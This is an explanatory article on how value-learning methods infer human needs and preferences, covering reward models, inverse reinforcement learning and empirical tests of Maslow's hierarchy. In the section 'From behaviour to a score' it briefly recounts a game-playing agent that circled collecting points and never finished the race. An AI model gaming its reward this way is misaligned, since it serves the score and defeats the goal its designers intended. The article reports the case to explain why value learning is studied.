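# Modelling plural human needs and motivations in value learning

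## Needs, motives, preferences and how machines learn them

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine infer what people want or value from their behaviour, judgements or words, so that it can act on what it infers. This branch of artificial intelligence draws on economics, psychology and moral philosophy, because inferring what a person wants requires assuming something about how human wants relate to one another. The best-known assumption is a hierarchy, usually credited to the psychologist Abraham Maslow, in which people see to food and safety before they turn to love and esteem. People might instead weigh their needs against one another, want enough of each and no more, or have aims that no common scale can measure. A machine that assumes the wrong structure could give someone bad advice even after observing her closely for years.

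### Four words that come apart

In one sense, a need is something whose lack harms a person, whether or not she wants it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that David Wiggins distinguished these categorical needs, where avoiding harm is part of what the word means, from instrumental needs, where the purpose could be almost anything (an arsonist needs a match). Brian Barry thought need required no special account, because "A needs X" is always short for "A needs X in order to Y", and only Y matters. But he conceded a core of cases in which Y falls within a narrow range, such as health. That concession is nearly enough for value learning, because a helper can often find out whether someone's health will suffer without first asking what she wants.

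Proposed thresholds for when a lack counts as harm range from bare existence to flourishing. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, suggests that ordinary speech sets the threshold at a life that is going well, so people can need friends as well as food. Colton also counts lacks that put a person in danger without harming them, so a driver needs a seatbelt even on journeys that end safely. Most people probably don't have such a definition in mind. Pölzler and Hannikainen (2022), in *The typicality effect in basic needs*, analysed lists from 95 residents of Britain and the United States of what they associated with "basic needs". All 95 gave examples, most often food, water and shelter, and none gave a condition such as "necessary to prevent harm", though asking for a list does invite examples.

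A motive is whatever moves a person to act. Thirst is a motive that usually accompanies a need for water, but *Knowledge of Need* (McLeod, 2011) describes cases where the two differ. A man whose medicine makes him thirsty has an urge to drink but no need to. A patient with a stomach injury may need water and also need not to drink it. McLeod concludes that nobody feels a need as such. People feel thirst or breathlessness, and someone, perhaps a doctor, infers the need from the feeling. Other philosophers hold that people do feel their needs. If McLeod is right, a person's reports of her feelings are good but not conclusive evidence of her needs.

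A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another. A value is something a person holds to be worth pursuing or respecting, and it can be a reason for a preference. For example, someone may prefer the train to the plane because she values a stable climate. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from such reasons. Usage in the field is looser. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), for instance, uses "value" for any subjective valuation of an outcome and invites readers to substitute "desire" or "preference".

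The distinctions are useful in difficult cases. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. His motive is craving. He presumably values his health, and he needs to stop. His preferences depend on when one asks, since he ranks smoking first when the packet is open and quitting first on a calm morning. Evans and his co-authors point out that a model could predict this man's behaviour very well and still fail to identify what he values. De Font-Reaulx describes a different smoker, who smokes only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. He has no inner conflict, and learning the truth would change his preference. Both men buy the same cigarettes, but the first could use help with self-control and the second could use accurate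 information.

McLeod's kidney patient presents the opposite problem. She needs dialysis but has never heard of it, so she has a need with no matching motive, and none of her past choices are evidence of it. On de Font-Reaulx's definition, a valuation is how a person would judge an outcome if she encountered it, so the patient may still value dialysis. But a machine could infer this only from some medical knowledge and the fact that she wants to live.

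Habit is a third reason people's actions may not reflect their preferences. Suppose a man drives towards his old office a month after his firm has moved. Habit is his motive, but he does not prefer the old street to the new one, and he would turn round if a passenger pointed out the mistake. An observer who treats every action as a choice will wrongly infer that he prefers the old street.

### From behaviour to a score

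The usual reason for having a machine learn what people want, rather than having its designers write the goal down, is that a written goal can fail to capture what the designers intended. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an artificial agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Researchers have therefore tried to infer the intended goal from evidence about people. Their methods differ mainly in the evidence they use and in what they assume about the person who produced it.

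The oldest idea comes from economics. When a shopper who could have had tea or coffee takes tea, economists say she has revealed a preference for tea. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if her choices also satisfy certain axioms of consistency, a utility function can represent them. This function gives each outcome a number, and she always chooses as if to make the expected number as large as possible. Revealed preference assumes that choices express preferences, that the person can rank any two outcomes, and that her rankings are consistent. It also provides little information about choices she has never faced. Gabriel gives the example of emergencies, which are among the cases where a helper most needs guidance.

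Inverse reinforcement learning applies the idea to behaviour that unfolds in many steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores situations or actions, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), starting with optimal behaviour and looking for the reward function that it optimises. Many reward functions always fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so it fits whatever a person does without explaining it. Beliefs add a further ambiguity. In an example from de Font-Reaulx, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf, either because he wants anchovies or because he wants tuna and has misread the label.

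Real people do not behave optimally, so most later work assumes noisy choice, which researchers also call Boltzmann rationality. The chance that a person picks an option c is proportional to an exponential of its reward:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × r(c))

The probability that a person chooses an option is exp(β × r) divided by the sum of exp(β × r) over all options, where r is the option's reward and β measures how reliably she picks what is best by her own lights. Suppose tea has reward 2 and coffee has reward 1. At β = 0 she chooses at random and takes tea half the time. She takes it 73% of the time at β = 1 and about 95% at β = 3, and the figure approaches 100% as β grows. The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer her reward function from her choices. It starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and shifts probability towards those under which her actual choices were likely.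 Because only the product of β and r enters the formula, choices alone cannot distinguish a person with mild preferences who chooses reliably from one with strong preferences who chooses less reliably.

The rule is popular partly because it applies to so many kinds of behaviour. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that it fits demonstrations, corrections, spoken instructions and even switching the robot off, provided that the learner can identify the options the person was choosing between and what each one meant for the robot. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on. The robot can therefore treat her action as a choice between it stopping where it is and finishing what it was doing, and infer that finishing had a low reward.

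The rule assumes that people's mistakes are random and become rarer as they become more serious, but the smoker's mistakes all go in the same direction. Evans and his co-authors built a model that allows for such mistakes by including hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overvalue whatever is available soon. For example, people take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. In one test, a simulated person walked to a doughnut shop twice and to a vegetarian café once. A model that allowed only for random mistakes inferred that she preferred doughnuts. From the same three observations, the model that allowed for temptation inferred that she probably preferred the café, though with a probability of only 0.59.

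Laidlaw and Dragan argue in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) that if a model of noisy choice cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, a learner that relies on it cannot recover the right reward from their behaviour. Adding known biases to the model helps, but nobody has a complete list of them. A learner also cannot infer people's biases from the same behaviour without some assumption about human psychology that comes from outside the data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations does not rule out the absurd hypothesis that people are trying to satisfy their preferences as little as possible.

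Much current work skips behaviour and asks people to compare. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a program at work and asked which they preferred. Apply the noisy-choice rule to two options, A and B, with β set to 1, and it simplifies to

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Statisticians know this as the Bradley-Terry model. Chess ratings use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward function until its predicted probabilities match the answers as closely as possible. The result is a reward model, a learned function that gives each outcome or answer one number for how good it is. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning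 in Continuous Control* (2025) sets out the same formula eight years later.

The comparison method assumes that all of a person's answers reflect a single scale, and that she errs more often only when two options are close together on it. Christiano and colleagues let people answer that they could not compare two clips, but left those answers out of the data. The finished reward model still gives both clips a number, so it ranks pairs that people had declined to judge, or scores them as equal.

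All these methods usually produce one number per outcome, but that number can reflect several motives. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, asked people to choose between two ways of splitting payoffs with a passive partner. Someone might pick a given split out of generosity, guilt, a wish to come out ahead, or indifference. The researchers compared 526 formulas for turning payoffs into a single utility and chose one with seven adjustable parameters, including separate weights for a person's own payoff and the other's. Most people gave some weight to a stranger's payoff, and roughly nine times as much to their own. A formula with no term for altruism would have recorded concern for others as a dislike of inequality. The single number can therefore reflect only the motives that the formula has terms for, combined in the way that the formula prescribes.

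### Where should she live?

Suppose an assistant is advising an older woman on where to live. She has three options, and the assistant has scored each from 0 to 10 on how well it would meet her needs for safety, company and self-direction, meaning control over her own days.

| | Safety | Company | Self-direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care home | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Her own flat | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Her daughter's house | 7 | 8 | 4 |

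The care home is the safest, the flat offers the most self-direction and the daughter's house offers the most company. All three are therefore undominated, meaning that no home matches another on every need and beats it on at least one. The assistant could rule out a dominated home without any theory of motivation, but any recommendation among these three implies some view about how the needs combine, even if nobody wrote that view down.

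Her past choices would not supply one. If she has lived in the flat for thirty years, revealed preference would rank it first, but she may have stayed out of habit, because she didn't know her daughter would welcome her, or because she values not being a burden. If she has never had a fall, her need for safety may never have influenced what she did. The assistant could instead ask her to compare the homes two at a time and fit a reward to each. The three rewards would rank the homes, but they would not show how much each need contributed to the ranking or help the assistant assess a fourth home.

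Psychologists can investigate the order in which people's motives take hold, and whether that order stays the same from year to year and from person to person. The order in which a helper ought to attend to someone's needs is a separate, ethical question. Gabriel argues that studying what people do or already believe cannot by itself answer an ethical question, because people can be mistaken. Even if the woman put self-direction ahead of safety every time she was asked, it would still be open to argument whether the assistant should do the same.

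## Maslow's claim that needs come in an order

The best-known account of the order in which people's motives emerge comes from one journal article, *A Theory of Human Motivation* (Maslow, 1943). Maslow drew mainly on his clinical experience and reported no new data. He described the theory as a framework for later research, which would decide whether it was correct. He also qualified it heavily, but most people who use the theory leave out his qualifications.

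### Five groups of needs

Maslow sorted the basic needs into five groups. The physiological needs include food, water and sleep. He thought it useless to list them all, because the number depends on how finely one divides them. The safety needs are for protection from danger and for a predictable world. He saw them most clearly in children, who can be terrified by illness, quarrels and broken routines. In healthy adults he found only traces, such as a liking for savings accounts, insurance and secure jobs. The love needs come next, and they include giving and receiving affection and having a place in a group. The esteem needs are for achievement, competence and independence, and also for reputation. Self-actualization comes last. It is the desire to become everything one is capable of becoming, whether as a parent, an athlete or a painter.

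Maslow ordered the groups by what he called prepotency, the power of an unmet need to dominate motivation ahead of other unmet needs. Someone who lacks food, safety, love and esteem will most probably want food more than anything else. If his hunger is extreme, he dreams about food, remembers it and imagines utopia as a place where food is plentiful. Once he has eaten, he starts to want safety. Once he is fairly safe, he wants friends or a partner, and may forget that he sneered at love when he was hungry. Maslow added that such extreme hunger is rare in a peaceful society, and that judging human goals by the behaviour of starving people gives a lopsided picture.

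Maslow usually used "need" to mean a motive. A well-fed man would still come to harm without food, but Maslow held that he in effect has no need for it, just as a full bottle has no emptiness, because hunger no longer moves him to act.

Two further desires, to know and to understand, do not fit neatly into Maslow's five groups of needs. He treated knowledge partly as a means to safety, but noticed that people often pursue it even when doing so puts them in great danger, so safety can't be their only reason. He tentatively gave the two desires a small hierarchy of their own, with knowing ahead of understanding. Later readers disagree about where they belong. Guest (2014), in *Maslow's Hierarchy of Needs*, places them in a sixth level that Maslow added late in life. Compton (2018), in *Self-Actualization Myths*, leaves them out of the hierarchy, arguing that nobody satisfies their curiosity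 and then moves on to the next need. Compton's is the better reading of the 1943 article. But if curiosity can override safety, the second need, at any stage, the five-step order is incomplete.

### The exceptions

Maslow wrote that the order was "not nearly as rigid" as he had made it sound. Most of the people he had worked with seemed to follow it roughly, but he described seven kinds of exception:

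- Some people seem to put self-esteem ahead of love. Maslow thought that they usually want love, and believe that strong, confident people are the ones who get it.
- Some people with an apparently innate drive to create go on creating although their basic needs are unmet.
- A life of deprivation can lower a person's aspirations for good. Someone who has known chronic unemployment may be content ever after with enough to eat.
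- People whom nobody loved in their first months may permanently lose the desire for affection. Maslow had in mind what psychiatrists then called the psychopathic personality.
- People who have always had enough of something underrate it. A man may give up his job to keep his self-respect, go hungry for six months, and then want the job back even at the price of his self-respect.
- People do not always act on what they want. Maslow claimed only that someone deprived of two needs will want the more basic one.
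- People with strong ideals may give up everything for them and become martyrs. Maslow thought this exception perhaps more important than all the others.

Only the creative people and the martyrs plainly reverse the order. On Maslow's account, the people who chase esteem are still seeking love, and the man who gave up his job returns to the usual order once he is hungry enough. The long-term unemployed and the people who never learned to love have lost a want, but their remaining wants keep the same order.

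People do not always act on their wants, so a machine could not infer Maslow's order from behaviour alone, even if everyone's wants followed it exactly. Asking people what they want might not reveal the order either. Maslow said that his order concerned consciously felt wants, but a few pages later he wrote that the basic needs are more often unconscious in the average person.

Maslow also denied that one need must be fully satisfied before the next appears. He supposed that an average citizen has satisfied 85% of her physiological needs, 70% of her safety needs, 50% of her love needs, 40% of her esteem needs and 10% of her need for self-actualization. A new need emerges gradually as the one before it is satisfied. When the earlier need is 10% satisfied, the next may be invisible. When it is 25% satisfied, the next may have emerged by 5%, and when it is 75% satisfied, by 90%. A straight line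 between those last two points implies that the average citizen's need for love has emerged by about 80%, because her safety needs are 70% satisfied, and her need for esteem by nearly half, because her love needs are 50% satisfied. Maslow called the satisfaction figures arbitrary, so the exact results are not reliable. But such a person feels several needs at once, and a small gain in safety would not automatically matter more to her than a large gain in companionship.

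Maslow thought that several or all of the basic needs usually shape behaviour together. For example, people eat for comfort as well as from hunger. He thought that habits and circumstances unrelated to needs also shape behaviour.

### Could a martyr refute the theory?

Maslow explained martyrs by "increased frustration-tolerance through early gratification". He argued that people whose basic needs were satisfied when they were young, above all in their first two years, develop a strong character and can later bear having those needs unmet. He added that habit also plays a part, since people who are used to hunger bear it better. He left it to future research to work out how the two tendencies balance.

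Together the two explanations make it possible to fit the theory to almost any outcome, if one looks at a person's childhood only after seeing what she did. Suppose a prisoner on hunger strike refuses food for weeks. If she had a secure childhood, she can refuse because early gratification made her strong. If she often went hungry as a child, she can refuse because she is used to hunger. If she instead gives in and eats, hunger has proved prepotent, as the theory predicts.

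Researchers could still test the explanation by assessing children's security first and then following them into adulthood. If early gratification helps people endure hardship, then among adults with similar ideals who face the same hardship, those with secure early years should hold out longer. If the deprived children held out just as long, a defender could appeal to habit again, so the researchers would have to fix in advance how much habit is supposed to contribute, and Maslow gave no figure for that.

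Even with a positive result, tolerance of hunger would explain only how the prisoner can go without food, not why she wants justice more than food. Maslow could reply that she wants food more but acts against that want. In that case she is no exception to his order, and her conduct could never have been evidence against it. Only evidence about what she wants could then refute the theory, and an observer would have to get that evidence from something other than the strike.

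### How the order became a pyramid

Compton points out that the 1987 third edition of Maslow's book *Motivation and Personality* still contained his qualifications, both the percentages and the exceptions. They dropped out of the popular version mostly through management writing. Bridgman, Cummings and Ballard searched Maslow's publications, journals and archived papers for *Who Built Maslow's Pyramid?* (2019) and found no pyramid.

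The historians traced the simplification to Douglas McGregor, a management scholar who used Maslow's ideas in a 1957 address at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. McGregor warned his audience that he would overgeneralise and ignore important qualifications. A magazine sent to all 30,000 members of the American Management Association then printed a version of the address that left out the warning and any reference to Maslow. That same year, a textbook by Keith Davis drew the needs as a flight of steps, with an executive raising a flag at the top. The earliest true pyramid they found appeared in a 1960 article by Charles McDermid, a consulting psychologist, who recommended the theory to managers seeking "maximum motivation at lowest cost". Textbook writers of the 1970s and 1980s adopted the pyramid because it was easy to teach and remember.

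Maslow lived for another ten years, and the historians found no sign that he ever objected. They suspect he welcomed the recognition and the consulting fees when he felt neglected by other psychologists. In Scientific American's *Who Created Maslow's Iconic Pyramid?*, an interview with the historians, the interviewer mentions a former student who remembered Maslow showing a slide of the pyramid in class. If the student remembered correctly, Maslow was willing to use the pyramid, whether or not he drew it.

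A pyramid with horizontal lines across it suggests that a person occupies one level at a time. Bridgman and his co-authors rightly prefer a ladder, since a climber has hands and feet on several rungs and can go down as well as up. But Maslow did write that "a satisfied need is not a motivator", and complained that every other theory he knew left out or contradicted this point, so they are too generous to him when they attribute the view to McGregor instead. He differed from the textbook version in thinking that most people's needs are only partly satisfied, so most needs continue to motivate them to some degree.

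The top of the pyramid also doesn't match Maslow's last views. In papers of 1967 and 1969 he argued that some people pursue truth, beauty or justice for reasons that go beyond their own interests, a motive now usually called self-transcendence. Guest counts it as a sixth level, though Maslow never published a revised list. Maslow also came to doubt that such motives follow automatically once the basic needs are satisfied, and Compton quotes him as saying that satisfying those needs may be necessary but is not sufficient. Buckler (2025), in *Maslow's greatest critic was... Maslow*, criticises educational psychologists for continuing to emphasise the older hierarchy.

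### Five claims under one name

As Bridgman and colleagues recount, Wahba and Bridwell reviewed the research in 1976 and called Maslow's theory "almost a nontestable theory", partly because of its loose language. Part of the difficulty is that people use the phrase "hierarchy of needs" for at least five different claims, four of which can be tested against evidence.

| Claim | In plain words | What would count against it |
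|---|---|---|
| Universal list | Everyone has these needs | People who go without one of them for years and come to no harm |
| Dominance | When two needs are equally unmet, people want the more basic one more | People badly short of both food and company who mostly want company |
| Sequence | People satisfy the more basic needs first | Many people who have plenty of esteem but little safety |
| Rated importance | People judge the more basic needs to be more important | Ratings that put esteem above food, or that follow no common order |
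| Moral priority | Helpers ought to attend to the more basic needs first | No observation of people's motives could refute it alone |

Maslow made the first claim cautiously, saying that his basic needs were more widely shared than everyday desires without claiming that they were universal to all cultures. To test it, a researcher needs a measure of harm that does not already assume the answer. Maslow suggested that anyone with a thwarted basic need could be called sick, just as a doctor calls someone sick who lacks vitamins. Researchers can check this if it is a prediction about health. But if it is a definition, nobody who lives without love can be called healthy, and no observation could count against the list.

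Maslow's word "prepotency" refers to dominance, which is the hardest claim to test in ordinary life. Hunger and loneliness have no common unit, so it is difficult to say when a person is equally short of food and company. The comparison is easier when a person is severely deprived of both, which is also the case Maslow was most confident about. His sixth exception separates wanting from acting, so the evidence would have to include what people want as well as what they do.

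The satisfaction percentages express the sequence claim, but which needs people can satisfy depends on what is available. People in a city under siege may have close friends and no safety, and still want safety most. Such a city would count against the sequence claim but not the dominance claim. Similarly, the flat of the older woman who is choosing a home serves her self-direction far better than her safety or company. Maslow counted independence among the esteem needs, so her flat best meets the need that should be met last of the three. This does not show what she wants most now, and a single case would not refute a claim about most people.

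Ratings can mislead in a similar way. Maslow expected people who have never gone hungry to underrate food, so a survey in which well-fed people rated food lowest would count against the claim about ratings but be consistent with what he said about dominance.

The moral claim is separate from all of these, since a charity might decide to feed people before offering them art classes even if they would rather have the classes.

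## Whether people's needs follow that order

Wahba and Bridwell's 1976 review covered ten studies that used factor analysis, three that asked people to rank their needs, and a large number of surveys. The factor-analytic and ranking studies supported Maslow's theory only in part, and the surveys supported it even less.

Factor analysis groups questions by how similarly people answer them. If people who worry about burglary also tend to worry about losing their jobs, and neither worry goes with loneliness, then safety and love look like separate needs. *Maslow's Hierarchy of Needs: An Empirical Perspective* (Replicability-Index blog, 2023) explains that the method can't show which need comes first, because it uses correlations across people, while Maslow's order concerns averages. If everyone in a survey rated food two points lower, food would drop in the order but every correlation would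 stay the same. Ranking studies test the order more directly, and according to the blog, none of those in the review produced the predicted order.

Wahba and Bridwell also looked at two claims about how needs change. The domination claim is that the less satisfied a need is, the more important it becomes. Surveys taken at a single time gave no clear evidence for this except for self-actualization, which is odd because Maslow expected deprivation to dominate people most at the bottom of the order. The activation claim is that satisfying one need makes the next one more important. Testing it properly requires following the same people over time, because comparing secure and insecure workers cannot show what the insecure ones would want if their jobs became safe. The studies that did this found no support for activation. Some one-time surveys seemed to support it, but Wahba and Bridwell thought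 their measurements were too poor to rely on. Poor measurement can also hide a real effect, so by 1976 the theory lacked support but nobody had clearly refuted it.

### Which needs people have met

Louis Tay and Ed Diener published a much larger test in 2011, *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World*. They used poll answers from 60,865 people in 123 countries to score whether each person had met each of six needs: food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery, and autonomy. They also used three measures of well-being: how people rated their lives as a whole, how often they had positive feelings, and how often they had negative ones.

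To find out whether people meet their needs in a fixed order, Tay and Diener borrowed a technique from educational testing. For each question in an exam, an item-response curve gives the chance that a student answers correctly, depending on her overall ability. Tay and Diener put needs in place of exam questions and overall fulfilment in place of ability. In a common version of the method, the curve for each need is

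P(need met) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's overall fulfilment, b is how hard the need is to meet, and a is how sharply the chance of meeting it rises as θ increases. On a strict ladder nobody has love without food, so the curve for food would lie above the curve for love at every level of θ. But the curves cross if the two needs have different values of a. Suppose food has a = 1 and b = −1, while love has a = 3 and b = 0. Among people with low overall fulfilment (θ = −1), half have enough food and 5% have love. At θ = 0 the figures are 73% and 50%. At θ = 1 they are 88% and 95%, so more people have love than enough food.

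Tay and Diener found a weak tendency towards Maslow's order, but some of their curves crossed, so no single order held at every level of fulfilment. The order among the psychological needs was fairly consistent from country to country, whereas whether people had met their needs for food, shelter and safety depended heavily on where they lived. A person in a poor country could easily have love and respect without enough to eat.

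This is evidence against the claim that people satisfy more basic needs first, but much weaker evidence about which needs they most want met. Even if the data had followed Maslow's order perfectly, they would not have settled what people most want, since most people might have food before they have respect simply because food is easier to get.

A smaller survey found almost no order in satisfaction. In *Linking individual differences in satisfaction with each of Maslow's needs*, Montag, Sindermann and colleagues (2020) gave 850 people a German questionnaire with ten statements about each of Maslow's five needs. On a scale from 1 to 6, average satisfaction was 4.07 for the physiological needs and between 4.29 and 4.34 for the other four. This is only weak evidence against Maslow's own estimates, in which satisfaction fell steeply from the bottom of the order to the top. The five scales use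 different statements, so a 4 for food may not mean the same as a 4 for self-actualization, and the answers about physiological needs were the least consistent with one another.

### Which needs people rank first

Montag and colleagues also asked the same 850 people to rank the five needs by how important each was to them, from 5 for the most important to 1 for the least. Belonging came first, and self-actualization came last.

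| Need | Average importance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Belonging | 3.64 | 1.29 |
| Physiological needs | 3.27 | 1.56 |
| Safety | 2.88 | 1.24 |
| Esteem | 2.66 | 1.24 |
| Self-actualization | 2.54 | 1.42 |

Montag and colleagues describe this as a strong departure from Maslow's order, partly because they take him to have held that self-actualization matters most. That is a misreading if importance means prepotency, since Maslow put the physiological needs first and self-actualization last. On that reading, the averages differ from his order only in ranking belonging first instead of third.

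People disagreed widely, though, which the averages don't show. If they had assigned the ranks at random, each need would have had a standard deviation of about 1.41. The standard deviation for the physiological needs was 1.56, so people were more divided about food and drink than they would have been if they had answered at random. Many must have ranked these needs at or near the top, and many others at or near the bottom, so an average rank of second describes few people well. In the strong form of Maslow's theory, as the Replicability-Index blog notes, any variation between individuals is measurement error, but error is unlikely to explain a split this wide.

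This result may not contradict Maslow, who expected people who have never gone hungry to underrate food. The respondents filled in the questionnaire online in exchange for feedback on their smartphone use, among other things, and probably few of them were short of food. The question asked only how important "the fulfillment of each need" was, so some may have ranked the needs by what they cherish and others by what they could not live without. The ranking is good evidence that well-fed people do not agree on an order of importance, but we can learn little from it about what starving people want.

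### Does safety have to come first?

Prepotency is easier to test if one asks what happens to the benefits of friendship or autonomy when a person is hungry or afraid. Suppose people rate their lives from 0 to 10. On one reading of Maslow's ladder, friends should do little for someone who is hungry, because hunger dominates her attention. If the needs instead contribute separately, friends should help her about as much as they help anyone else. The two views could predict scores like these:

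| | Ladder | Separate contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry, no friends | 4 | 4 |
| Hungry, with friends | 4 | 6 |
| Fed, no friends | 6 | 6 |
| Fed, with friends | 8 | 8 |

In the ladder column, having friends adds two points for a fed person and none for a hungry one. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning the effect of one thing depends on the level of another. Interactions between needs should be large if needs form a strict ladder and absent if each need contributes separately.

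Tay and Diener found that each need was related to well-being largely regardless of whether the others were met. Interactions between individual needs added at most about 1% to the variation in well-being that they could explain. The needs most closely related to well-being varied with the kind of well-being measured. People's ratings of their lives were most closely related to food and shelter, positive feelings to social support and respect, and negative feelings to food and shelter, respect, and autonomy.

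The 1% figure is less decisive than it sounds, because an interaction explains little variation when few people lack the basic need. This example uses the scores in the ladder column and assumes that half of all people have friends, whether or not they are fed, and that life ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points. The interaction then explains about 6% of the variation in ratings if half the population is hungry, but only about 2% if one person in ten is, even though having friends still doesn't raise hungry people's ratings. So 1% is less than a strict ladder would produce in either population, but it could be consistent with a milder version. Comparing the size of the benefit for secure and insecure people is more informative.

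Several researchers have made that comparison using needs from self-determination theory, which holds that everyone needs autonomy (acting by one's own choice), competence (feeling effective) and relatedness (warm ties with others). Vermote, Waterschoot and colleagues (2021), in *Do Psychological Needs Play a Role in Times of Uncertainty?*, describe a 2015 study by Chen and colleagues, who surveyed people with good reason to feel insecure: 224 young adults in South Africa, where the main threat was crime, and 357 poor adults in China, where it was lack of money. In both places, people who felt safer reported higher well-being, and so did people whose three psychological needs were better satisfied. The link between need satisfaction and well-being was about equally strong whether or not people felt safe.

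Chen and colleagues also asked people how much they wanted to have these psychological needs satisfied, which comes closer to what Maslow meant by prepotency than any measure of well-being does. His theory predicts that these desires appear once a person is secure, so people who felt unsafe should have wanted autonomy, competence and relatedness less. In both countries they wanted them more, though in China this held only among people whose sense of financial security was below a certain level. Only 5% of the South Africans and 8% of the Chinese reported very low safety, and Maslow was most confident about extreme deprivation. But he also thought that a need emerges gradually as the one before it is satisfied, so some trace of his pattern should have shown up at moderate levels of safety too.

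Vermote and colleagues ran their own test during Belgium's first Covid lockdown, which began on 18 March 2020. Within ten days, 5,118 Dutch-speaking adults had answered questions about their fears over health, money, supplies and how the situation would develop. They also reported how far their three psychological needs were satisfied, and how far other people or circumstances actively frustrated those needs, for example by making them feel coerced or rejected. The researchers then tested how well these answers predicted life satisfaction, sleep quality, anxiety and symptoms of depression. On one reading of Maslow, the psychological needs should have predicted little once the researchers accounted for how insecure people felt.

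They predicted all four outcomes. The table gives standardised coefficients. Each is the number of standard deviations the outcome changes when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed.

| | Life satisfaction | Sleep quality | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecurity | −0.13 | −0.19 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Needs satisfied | 0.32 | 0.11 | −0.24 | −0.18 |
| Needs frustrated | −0.26 | −0.18 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

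Insecurity was the strongest predictor of anxiety. This is unsurprising because both scales ask about worry, but removing the item about worrying from the anxiety scale made little difference. The psychological needs predicted life satisfaction and depression more strongly than insecurity did.

For three of the four outcomes, the interaction between insecurity and the psychological needs was too small to distinguish from zero. For depression it was detectable in this large sample, but including it raised the share of variation explained only from 51% to 52%. Its direction was also the opposite of what a hierarchy of needs would predict. The coefficient linking frustrated needs to depression was 0.32 among people who felt relatively secure and 0.45 among those who felt very insecure. The link between satisfied needs and lower depression was also slightly stronger among insecure people. If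 anything, insecure people had more to gain from a sense of autonomy and close relationships.

The participants were not in great danger. About 70% had a degree or similar qualification, and their worries about money and medicine averaged around the middle of the scale or lower. Richard Ryan, one of the founders of self-determination theory, co-authored the study. The main results come from a single survey, so low mood may have led people to report both more frustration and more depression. When 835 participants answered again a week later, frustrated needs still predicted changes in all four outcomes, but satisfied needs no longer predicted any. The evidence that satisfying needs helps insecure people is therefore weaker than the evidence that frustrating them does harm.

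Some studies offer Maslow limited support. Vermote and colleagues report that Rasskazova and colleagues surveyed two large samples of Russian employees in precarious jobs in 2016. In one sample, workers who felt safer gained somewhat more from having their psychological needs satisfied. Maslow's hierarchy predicts this interaction, but the effect was small. In 2001, Sheldon and colleagues asked students to recall a satisfying event and an unsatisfying one. Security ranked seventh out of ten needs when the students rated how far the satisfying event had met each of them, but a lack of security ranked third for the unsatisfying event. People may notice safety mostly when it is missing, as Maslow thought, while still caring about other things.

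Insecurity can also make other needs harder to meet. In the Belgian data, people who felt more insecure had less satisfied and more frustrated psychological needs, and this accounted for part of the link between insecurity and poor mental health. Someone afraid of infection may stop seeing her friends and become lonely. Safety would then come before friendship in the sense that she needs it to see her friends, though she wants their company as much as ever. An observer who saw only that frightened people have fewer visitors might wrongly conclude that they wanted company less.

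### Can other needs make up for a missing one?

Most of these results come from regression, which estimates how much well-being rises on average as each need is better satisfied. A regression without interactions assumes that satisfying one need more can make up for satisfying another less. But self-determination theory describes its three needs as necessary, which suggests that no amount of company could make up for a complete lack of autonomy. People who flourished without one of the three would be evidence against that claim.

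Researchers can use necessary-condition analysis to look for people who have high well-being even though a need is largely unsatisfied. They plot everyone on a chart, with satisfaction of the need along the bottom and well-being up the side. If high well-being requires satisfying the need, the upper left corner of the chart will be empty, because nobody with low satisfaction will have high well-being. The researchers then draw a ceiling line along the top of the occupied area. The effect size, d, is the empty area above that line divided by the whole area in which people could have fallen.

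Suppose that autonomy and engagement at work both run from 1 to 7, as in the example Olafsen and Marescaux (2026) use to explain the method in *The bare necessities*. Nobody with autonomy below 3 has engagement above 4, and nobody with autonomy below 5 has engagement above 6. The empty area is then a block 2 wide and 3 high plus another 2 wide and 1 high, or 8 squares out of 36, so the effect size d is 0.22. Researchers conventionally treat 0.1 as the smallest effect worth taking seriously and 0.3 as large. They also shuffle the data thousands of times to remove any link between need and well-being, and check how often an equally large empty area appears by chance.

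Ding and Kuvaas (2025), in *Exploring the Necessary Roles of Basic Psychological Needs at Work*, applied the method to 550 German employees and to 417 British and American ones, whose well-being they measured two weeks after their needs. The effect sizes ranged from 0.06 to 0.45. For vigour at work, they were between 0.25 and 0.28 for all three needs in the German sample, and 0.26 for autonomy, 0.44 for competence and 0.16 for relatedness in the British and American sample. For satisfaction with life as a whole, most were around 0.1, which makes sense because someone who is lonely at work may have good friends elsewhere. No German employee who scored below 3 out of 5 for autonomy, 3.5 for competence or 3 for relatedness reported the highest possible enjoyment of their work.

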